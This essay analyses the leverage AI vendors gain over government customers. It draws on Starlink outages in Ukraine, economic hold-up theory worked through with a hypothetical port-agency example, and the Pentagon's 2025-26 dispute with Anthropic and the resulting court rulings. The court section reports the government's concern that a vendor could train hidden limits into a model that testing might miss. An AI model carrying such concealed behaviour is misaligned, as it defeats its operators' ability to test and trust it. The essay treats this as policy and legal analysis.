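SpaceX controls its satellite internet service, Starlink, in much the way a vendor controls a hosted AI model, and can switch it on or off by area. Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX, foreign governments and private donors supplied the terminals. The public has not seen a complete set of terms for their use, so it is hard to say what SpaceX had promised, and people still dispute some of what it did.

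In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, with explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, because coverage there had never been active. He said that Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, and that he had refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war.

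Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that he had wrongly concluded from his conversations with Musk that Musk made the decision that night. Musk now told him that the policy had already been in place, that the Ukrainians had not known about it, and that he had only reaffirmed it. The correction relies on Musk's word, so it does not independently establish when the policy began.

According to the corrected account, Musk refused to supply a service that Ukraine did not already have, and did not change an existing arrangement. Musk has also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from turning on the service there without the US government's approval. If so, the company also had a legal reason to refuse. SpaceX still deserves criticism for failing to tell a military that depended on it where the coverage ended. If Isaacson's first version was right, SpaceX changed the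 service unilaterally and without warning in the middle of an operation.

The second episode occurred during Ukraine's offensive in the Kherson region later that month. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of Kherson. Staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost communications, drones lost their connection, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later retook the town. Reuters could not establish exactly when Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate but did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and referred to an earlier statement that the company was fully committed to serving Ukraine.

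If Reuters is right, this was a unilateral change, because the troops had a working service and SpaceX took it away. No published agreement gave the company that right, and nobody has reported that it gave notice. The people who spoke to Reuters said Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear response from Russia. That is a serious worry, but it concerns how Ukraine was conducting the war rather than a fault in Starlink.

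In October 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Ukrainian soldiers were losing their Starlink connections as they advanced into territory that Russia had held, which gives Reuters' account some support. The report confirms that outages occurred, but it also fits a less damaging explanation, that SpaceX had kept the service off in Russian-held areas to stop Russian troops from using it and was slow to extend coverage as the front moved. In that case the company would not have withdrawn any service. The classification therefore depends on whether the terminals had been working in the same place before the signal stopped, as Reuters' account implies.

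SpaceX openly acknowledged a third restriction in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. She said no agreement covered this use. If the terms excluded drone control, SpaceX was enforcing them, but if they didn't mention it and SpaceX had tolerated it for months, this looks more like a new restriction.

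A better contract can settle such questions in advance. The *New York Times* reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon had agreed to buy several hundred new terminals for Ukraine on terms that let the Pentagon decide where they would work.

### When the government wants a restriction removed

The same test applies to a government. Suppose a new director of the Port Inspection Agency wants the files on dock workers that the contract forbids. She can offer Tolliver more money to lift the ban. She can also end the contract and hire a competitor, because Tolliver accepted that possibility when it signed. But she can't cancel the ban on her own and keep using the model, because changing the terms requires both parties' written agreement.

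If Tolliver refuses, she might threaten to withhold payment for work it has already done. Like the fishermen, she would then be offering only what she already owed in return for a new concession. Federal courts judge such cases by a test that goes back to *Fruhauf Southwest Garment Co. v. United States* (1953). A contractor must show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no other choice and that the government's coercive acts had put it in that position. A warning that the agency will use its agreed right to end the contract would not normally count as coercion. The Pentagon was likewise free to ask Anthropic to drop its two bans, so any complaint has to be about the pressure that followed.

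New circumstances can also justify changing the restrictions, but only as far as those circumstances require. An emergency like the container of explosives would justify making an exception to the ban for one night's search, but not removing the ban.

A new administration with a mandate from voters for tougher port security seems to have a better reason to rewrite an old contract than Tolliver's board does. It also has more power, since it can ask the legislature to change the law. But it may still have to pay for breaking the government's promises. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and several lenders sued. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract.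 Congress had been free to change the rules, but the government still had to compensate the lenders it had made promises to. In the lead opinion, Justice David Souter pointed out that the government benefits from being held to its word, because companies would otherwise be less willing to deal with it.

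## How dependence increases a vendor's leverage

When choosing a supplier, the Port Inspection Agency can reject any restriction it dislikes and hire one of Tolliver's competitors. A year after it hires Tolliver, the competitors still exist, but the agency has connected Tolliver's model to its cargo database, trained its inspectors to use the model and moved the clerks to other jobs. It might now accept a restriction that it would once have rejected. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits another's dependence to extract terms that the other would not have accepted before becoming dependent.

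### The theory of hold-up

"Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process" (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, is a classic account of how one party to a deal can exploit the other's dependence. In one example, a printer installs a press and rents it to a publisher for 5,500 dollars a day. The next-best customer would pay only 3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a discount of almost 2,000 dollars a day, and the printer is still better off agreeing than renting to someone else. At that price he can't recover the cost of the press, so he wouldn't have bought it if he had expected the publisher to demand the discount.

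The printer is vulnerable to pressure from his customer, and the port agency to pressure from its supplier, because each has spent money on something that is worth much less outside the relationship.

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson called the change from competition to dependence the "fundamental transformation". Ten firms may bid for a contract on equal terms, but the winner then gains an advantage over the other nine because it and the customer adapt to each other. Much of this adaptation is learning. For example, inspectors learn which of the model's answers to check twice, and that skill loses much of its value when the customer switches models.

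No contract can prevent hold-up by settling every question in advance, because the parties can't foresee every use of a system or describe every use precisely enough for a court to apply the description. Oliver Hart started from this fact in developing the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. When something comes up that the contract does not cover, whoever controls the asset decides. In practice, that is Tolliver if it hosts the model and the agency if Tolliver delivers it.

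Hart's theory also explains why nobody should want one side to hold all the control. An agency will not reorganise its work around Tolliver's model, however good, if it fears that Tolliver will then use its control to force better terms. A vendor won't pay to train a special version for ports if it expects the agency to do the same.

### A worked example

Suppose Tolliver's system is worth 100 a year to the agency after fees (in thousands of dollars, say), and the best rival's is worth 85. The agency is planning for two years. Both systems cost the same to set up, so before the award, set-up costs don't affect its choice. Tolliver's leverage is the amount the agency would lose by choosing the rival.

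| Situation | Value of Tolliver's system over two years | Value of going to the rival | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 2 × 100 = 200 | 2 × 85 = 170 | 200 − 170 = 30 |
| After integration, with no service during the switch | 200 | 1.5 × 85 − 40 = 87.5 | 200 − 87.5 = 112.5 |
| After integration, with Tolliver serving during the switch | 200 | 0.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 85 − 40 = 137.5 | 200 − 137.5 = 62.5 |

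Before the award, Tolliver's leverage comes entirely from having a better product.

Now suppose the agency has integrated the system and is considering the next two years. Switching would cost 40 and leave the port without a system for six months, so the agency would get only a year and a half of the rival's service. The vendor's better product still accounts for 30 of its leverage of 112.5, while the cost of switching adds 40 and the lost half-year of the rival's service adds 42.5.

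If Tolliver has to keep serving the agency during those six months, the agency gains 50 in that time and Tolliver's leverage falls to 62.5, which is still about twice what it was before the award.

These numbers determine which demands Tolliver can win. Suppose Tolliver wants to ban the agency from using its model to choose which ships to board, and the ban would reduce the model's value to the agency by 70 over the two years, to 130. Before the award, the agency would hire the rival instead, which is worth 170. After integration, leaving is worth only 87.5, so the agency would accept the ban. With six months of guaranteed service, leaving is worth 137.5, so the agency would refuse the ban and leave.

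The leverage figure is the most the agency would give up. In a real bargain it would usually give up less, because Tolliver also loses money when a customer leaves. If Tolliver makes a profit of 30 a year on the contract, a break costs it 60, and an agency that knows this may refuse its demands and expect it to back down. Refusing is riskier if Tolliver sincerely objects to the boardings and will accept the loss. A vendor with a moral objection can therefore have more leverage than one selling the same product only for profit.

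The example also counts six months without a system as a loss of 42.5. That may be fair if the only result is late paperwork, but it is far too low if a bomb gets through the port in those months. An official who faces even a small risk of deaths may concede much more than 112.5 to keep the system running, and she may have to decide before anyone has worked out the risk. However, if the rival's next model is as good as Tolliver's, Tolliver loses part of its leverage without the agency doing anything.

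### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it can be to replace a vendor. Shortly before the break, a senior administration official admitted that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official added that any break would need "an orderly replacement". The admission is good evidence because it weakened the government's own bargaining position.

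Michael, the under secretary, gave a more dramatic account. He said he told Hegseth in early 2026 that the department might depend on one software provider with no alternative, and that this shocked the whole leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). By then he was defending the government's measures against Anthropic and had a reason to make the dependence sound alarming, but his account agrees with the official's.

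The slow part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon was reworking what people had built around it. Swapping one model for another was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

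Staff had also learned how Claude tended to behave. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes after switching to a model that made different ones. The example's switching cost of 40 would have to include the errors they missed this way.

Air Force Times reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows, and that one agency's chief information officer also planned to delay, betting on a settlement. By delaying, the people who run a system can add to a vendor's leverage even after the leadership has decided to replace it.

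The deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved several times. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August 2026. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. That made the deadline 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a nearly identical memo from 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Davies could also exempt mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

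The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. According to press reports collected in the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), US Central Command still relied on Claude, through Maven, to assess intelligence and identify targets, because Claude was too deeply integrated to remove. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

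By 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90 percent complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" to newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. He also said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March, however, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The new models may have improved in the six months between these statements, but neither Michael nor the contractor offered any measurements.

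On 5 October the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson separately confirmed this to MeriTalk. The BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes people familiar with the matter as saying Claude had been in use until the previous week, including in operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago" unless they meant an earlier period or a part of the system he wasn't counting.

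Even that may not have been complete. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article, so it deserves some caution. His answer doesn't exclude office work, though he may just have been speaking loosely. He seemed clearer about the future when he said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not an option, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

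The removal took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement to the department's statement, which was slower than planned but much faster than Saunders had expected. The department never had to spend six months without a system. Claude was already running on machines that Anthropic could not access, and the company had offered to help with the move. Anthropic's leverage was therefore closer to 62.5 than to 112.5 in the example. It was not enough to keep the two bans, because the department preferred to bear the cost of leaving.

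### Who is answerable for the dependence

An agency that knows a system's restrictions and still builds its work around it has little reason to be surprised when the vendor insists on them. Claude entered the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, but the department signed the agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, under Hegseth. Michael has accepted part of the blame, telling reporters in September that relying on only one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any vendor might fall behind its competitors.

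The vendor usually helps to create the dependence. Anthropic courted US national security officials more aggressively than its rivals did, according to Reuters reporting in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Michael said Anthropic's competitors had made less use of forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation and fit the product to its needs. Low prices can also create dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for one dollar. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer (2007) describe how sellers in markets with high switching costs commonly offer bargains to win customers, then exploit them once they are locked in.

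Anthropic followed the first half of that pattern, but there is little sign that it followed the second. Its two bans were in the defence policy from the beginning, so it did not add them after the military came to need Claude. Selling hard is also different from deceiving the buyer. If Tolliver's salesman had promised that the usage policy was "just boilerplate", the agency would have a real grievance when Tolliver enforced it.

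The prime contractor can also be responsible for an agency's dependence on a model. Palantir chose to build parts of Maven around Claude, and a contractor in that position may prefer to get a product working quickly rather than make the model easy to replace. If the agency wants to be able to replace the model, it has to ask for that and pay for it.

It seems fairest to hold the agency responsible for having no alternative, since only the agency can decide to fund one, and the vendor responsible for what it does to encourage reliance and how it later uses that reliance. If Tolliver urged the agency to move its clerks to other jobs, it owes the agency a longer warning before leaving than a vendor that advised keeping a few of them. Because the inspectors and the public are responsible for none of this but suffer much of the harm when the system stops, a vendor can't simply tell the agency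 that it should have planned better and switch the model off.

### Old restrictions and new uses

A vendor that enforces an agreed restriction can object that the theory of hold-up doesn't apply to it, and the objection is correct for any use the parties had in mind when they signed. Tolliver demanded the ban on personal files when the agency still had other bidders, and the agency weighed the ban against the quality of the product before signing. When Tolliver enforces the ban against such a use today, it asks for nothing more than the agency agreed to, so it isn't taking advantage of the agency's dependence.

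But the harm a restriction does can change after the agency has agreed to it. Suppose the agency expected the ban on files to reduce the value of Tolliver's system by 5 over two years, to 195, while the rival's system was worth 170. Then a smuggling gang starts recruiting crane drivers. The inspectors want to know who was on shift whenever a container vanished, and the ban now reduces the system's value by 60 over the next two years, to 140. If the agency had known this at the start, it would have hired the rival. Now leaving is worth only 87.5, less than the 140 it gets by staying, so it stays and accepts the ban.

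Tolliver has made no new demand, but the agency is bound by a term it would not have accepted for this purpose. Tolliver's position is even stronger if it is willing to sell an exception. Before the award, the agency would have paid at most 30 to lift the ban, because the rival offered 170 without it. After integration, it would pay up to 60. The extra 30 comes from the agency's dependence, even though the restriction predates that dependence.

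Klein and his co-authors thought something similar had happened in the car industry. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. The exclusive deal protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for one customer. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. By their account, the terms became a burden on General Motors, and Fisher refused to ease them until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase (2000) went back to the records and argued that Fisher had not taken advantage of General Motors at all. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Fisher behaved, but it illustrates how a term that both sides accepted for good reasons can give one of them unexpected power.

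How much this matters for Anthropic's bans depends on the use. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were foreseen, because the bans name them. But the official who spoke to Axios said there was considerable grey area around both categories, and that the Pentagon could not work by negotiating individual uses with the company. A new kind of drone defence or intelligence analysis could fall into that grey area years after an officer had accepted the terms.

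Even then, the vendor is not wrong to insist on what the agency signed. But the unexpected cost is a reason to reopen the term, and a vendor that refuses to discuss a use neither side imagined starts to look as if it is exploiting its luck. The parties can agree at the outset to review the restrictions once a year, or whenever the agency identifies a use the contract didn't anticipate. Such a clause gives both sides less certainty. Tolliver may find that the agency reopens the ban on files every January, and a vendor that expects this may hold out for stricter wording at the start.

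### Making the vendor easier to leave

The simplest way for the agency to reduce Tolliver's leverage is to secure a transition period. In the example, six months of guaranteed service removes 50 of the 112.5. Federal contracts have long had clauses for this. One standard option lets the government extend a service contract for up to six months, and a continuity clause can require the outgoing contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days. Both apply after the contract would otherwise have ended, so they go further than the duty to keep working during a dispute. Hegseth claimed something similar for the Pentagon without citing a clause. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that he declared Anthropic would continue to serve the department in the same post that barred military contractors from dealing with the company.

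A vendor will charge for this promise, because it has to keep staff and servers ready for a customer that is leaving. It may also have to support work it has come to oppose. The contract can limit that problem by keeping the agreed restrictions in force until the last day, so Tolliver never has to help with the files during the handover. Six months may not be enough. The Pentagon missed its first deadline by more than a month, so the agency should test how long a replacement takes before choosing the period.

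The rights to pin a tested version and roll back a bad update largely protect the agency against a different threat, that Tolliver will alter the model unless the agency gives way. But an agency that stays on an old model falls behind because, as Michael put it, the leader in the field changes every month. A model worth 100 today might be worth 80 next year compared with what competitors' customers are getting. To roll back an update, the agency must have stored the old version and kept its other software compatible with both versions. It must also accept the return of any security flaw the update had fixed.

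These rights don't help if Tolliver hosts the model and cuts off access altogether. The agency would need its own copy to keep using the model. Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds the program and releases it if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. An agency could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights. It would then need enough computing power to run them, and the vendor would want a high price, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole product.

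Wei and Shu would go further and make the models interchangeable. In their design, the state owns the software that sends tasks to a model, checks the answers and records what happened. Every model's output is converted to a common format before anyone uses it, so the agency can replace one model without rebuilding the rest of the system. The agency also plans a reduced service for days when no suitable model is available. For example, inspectors could sort the riskiest manifests by hand.

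Suppose the port agency spends 20 on connecting and testing the rival's model before any dispute begins. Switching then costs only 10 more and takes no time, so leaving is worth 170 − 10 = 160 and Tolliver's leverage drops by 72.5, to 40. If Tolliver would take as much as its leverage allowed whenever it exploited the agency's dependence, the spending is worthwhile once the chance of that happening is above about 28 percent. The standby model is worth more than this calculation implies, because the agency could also use it if Tolliver's system broke down or Tolliver went bankrupt.

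Keeping models replaceable also has less obvious drawbacks. The agency has to certify and monitor at least two models, and inspectors have to learn the mistakes each one makes. A common format may not support the things the best model does better than the others. A vendor that expects to be easy to replace also has less reason to build something special for the customer, as Hart's theory predicts. Anthropic trained a separate version of Claude to handle classified material, and it might not have done so for a customer that planned to rotate its suppliers every few months.

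Shallow integration also makes a tool less useful. One US official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform, where he could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect a model to his inbox. A standalone tool is easy to replace partly because nobody has come to rely on it.

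A second supplier also helps only if its terms differ from the first one's. If both ban compiling personal files, the agency can't get around the ban by switching vendors. Michael wanted all the vendors on identical terms that allowed every lawful use, which would remove their leverage over permitted uses but leave the department exposed to differences in quality. In the port example, 30 of Tolliver's leverage comes from its better model, and the agency can't remove that part through a contract. It can only pay for a better rival or accept a worse model, so for some work a government still depends on a sole supplier.

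Wei and Shu propose a pre-purchase test of whether an agency's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Port Inspection Agency could answer this with a drill in which it disconnects Tolliver's model on a quiet day without warning the inspectors, starts the standby and counts how many ships leave late.

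## The Anthropic dispute and the two court rulings

The Pentagon had been using Claude under existing terms since 2024, and in the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic for new ones. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were negotiated terms for the partners that supplied Claude. Pentagon officials knew about the bans but may never have formally accepted them, so the bans were less clearly negotiated terms for the department.

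Nothing the department did in 2025 suggests that it thought the bans were dangerous. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in June it joined GSA in clearing Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified work. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

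When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It was refusing to sell on the government's terms for the new platform and declining to amend the terms already in force for the systems that were running. It added no restriction in either case, so it made no unilateral change. The government was the one seeking different terms, which it was entitled to do.

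### Three months of bargaining

Amodei and Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei mostly gave practical reasons for the bans. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. In January he told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise.

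Anthropic also had a reason for keeping the two bans that no improvement in Claude would remove. It said that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. A better model might therefore have ended the dispute over weapons, but probably not the one over surveillance. The department had some reason to think Anthropic was taking a moral position as well as giving a technical warning.

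Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The two courts later disagreed about how much this publicity mattered.

The Anthropic executive's question about a military operation, which also came up during this period, was at most a first step towards enforcement, and Anthropic took no further steps. The government's own file does not record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence or about the operation's legality or morality. Only a moral concern would support the charge that the company was judging military decisions.

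### The ultimatum, the ban and the designations

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that its models were unsafe. But he threatened Anthropic with the designation and the Defense Production Act. He also said that he would stop the company from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency unless it accepted all lawful uses by that Friday.

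Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that needed to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and an internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

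The written justification came later. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract with the words "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received letters about the designations the same day, but it did not receive the determination behind one of the designations until 19 March, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026).

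If the government had only stopped its own purchases, that would have been the buyer's equivalent of a refusal to sell. These orders went further by also restricting whom other companies could deal with.

### Two statutes and two courts

The two designations relied on different statutes (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*, 2026). One was 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress wrote for the Pentagon's national security systems. The other was 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which agencies across the government can use. Challenges under the second statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

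| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

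The two courts initially ruled differently. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war. The judges said they were not yet deciding who was right, but they had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

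### The California judgment

Michael's memorandum had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that they did not. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may secretly damage a system, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in a negotiation. Lin cited a 2010 Senate report that raised concerns about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions, which described sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

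As a fallback, the government argued that a company this hostile might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no reason in the government's file to expect that. The government had by then conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other large model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining ground was that it no longer trusted the company, and Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the word "adversary" would not restrict anything.

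Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. His six letters to the committees did not discuss any such measures. An obvious one was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Anthropic had offered. The department's rules also assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

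Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials gave the company no chance to respond before they acted, although it could easily have corrected their mistaken belief that it could access deployed models. She relied partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier that month. That court held that the Pentagon should have given a company notice and a hearing before publicly labelling it a "Chinese military company".

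For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. It mainly argued that the dispute was about a contract, and that it would have responded the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence.

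Lin rejected this argument for several reasons. The two bans had been in place for two years without trouble, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that if this were true, signing the contract would not have protected the company, so its refusal to sign could not be the whole explanation.

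She also inferred from Michael's friendly email of 4 March that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal. But the email would also make sense if the designation was meant to force Anthropic to accept the disputed term. In that case, Anthropic's refusal to accept the term caused the designation after all, although the email would still be poor evidence that Michael really feared sabotage.

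The government normally has more freedom when it acts as a buyer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish collector in Kansas said he had lost his county contract because he criticised the commissioners. The Supreme Court gave him some protection, but told judges to weigh his speech against the county's legitimate interests as a customer. Lin thought this more lenient test did not fit the measures against Anthropic, because a customer does not order third parties to stop dealing with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too, since the measures went far beyond any danger the government had identified.

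Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the department could still choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion a month later, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under the 2018 Act and the Constitution.

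Much of the majority's reasoning depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from Anthropic's later petition, that the majority used a dictionary meaning of "manipulate", "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks is manipulating the model because it is arranging how the model will operate, even if the company acts openly and means no harm. Anthropic's sincere concern about safety was therefore not a defense, since the majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

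The majority still had to find a real risk that Anthropic would do this. Anthropic could train limits into its models, as it already had for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also strongly wanted the Pentagon to observe two further limits, which the Pentagon had rejected. The majority concluded it was reasonable to fear that the company would build those two limits into a later version of Claude.

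By the time of the appeal, the government said its "true concern" was a hidden limit that Anthropic might add before deployment and that testing might miss, which was not the danger Michael's memorandum had emphasised. It cited the company's behaviour over several months and its own earlier experience with Claude, and asked the judges to defer to Hegseth's prediction. Anthropic called this a "retreat" and said the designation was "in search of a justification", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

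Katsas and Rao had seemed open to the government's argument in May. Katsas said that a model might not work as the government wants and remains unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model has this problem, including the ones that replaced Claude. Anthropic stood out because it openly wanted limits its customer had refused. Its beliefs therefore mattered to the result as evidence of what it might do, even though the majority thought them irrelevant to whether a trained refusal counts as manipulation.

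That evidence is fairly weak. Anthropic's two bans had been in a contract for two years, and nobody has shown that the company hid a limit from the department. But a court reviewing an official's prediction about national security asks only whether the official could reasonably make it. A company that says it cannot in good conscience permit a use gives the official at least some reason to wonder what it will do next.

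### Refusing a term and speaking about it

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that excluding Claude did the company real harm, but disagreed with her about why the department excluded it. In the passage quoted by Reason, Katsas wrote that the department acted "because Anthropic refused to agree to a contract term" that the department considered essential to national security.

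Katsas used much the same timeline as Lin. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in that time the department had given it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, since Hegseth also complained there that Anthropic would not give the department unrestricted access.

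The majority treated Anthropic's refusal as a business decision, separate from what the company said about it. They did not hold that a company loses its free speech rights once it starts to negotiate. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) helps to explain the distinction. In that case, law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus in protest at the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Supreme Court held that excluding recruiters was conduct, and that an observer would not know it was a protest unless the schools explained it. Similarly, someone who knew only that Anthropic had not signed a contract could not tell whether it objected to mass surveillance or to the price.

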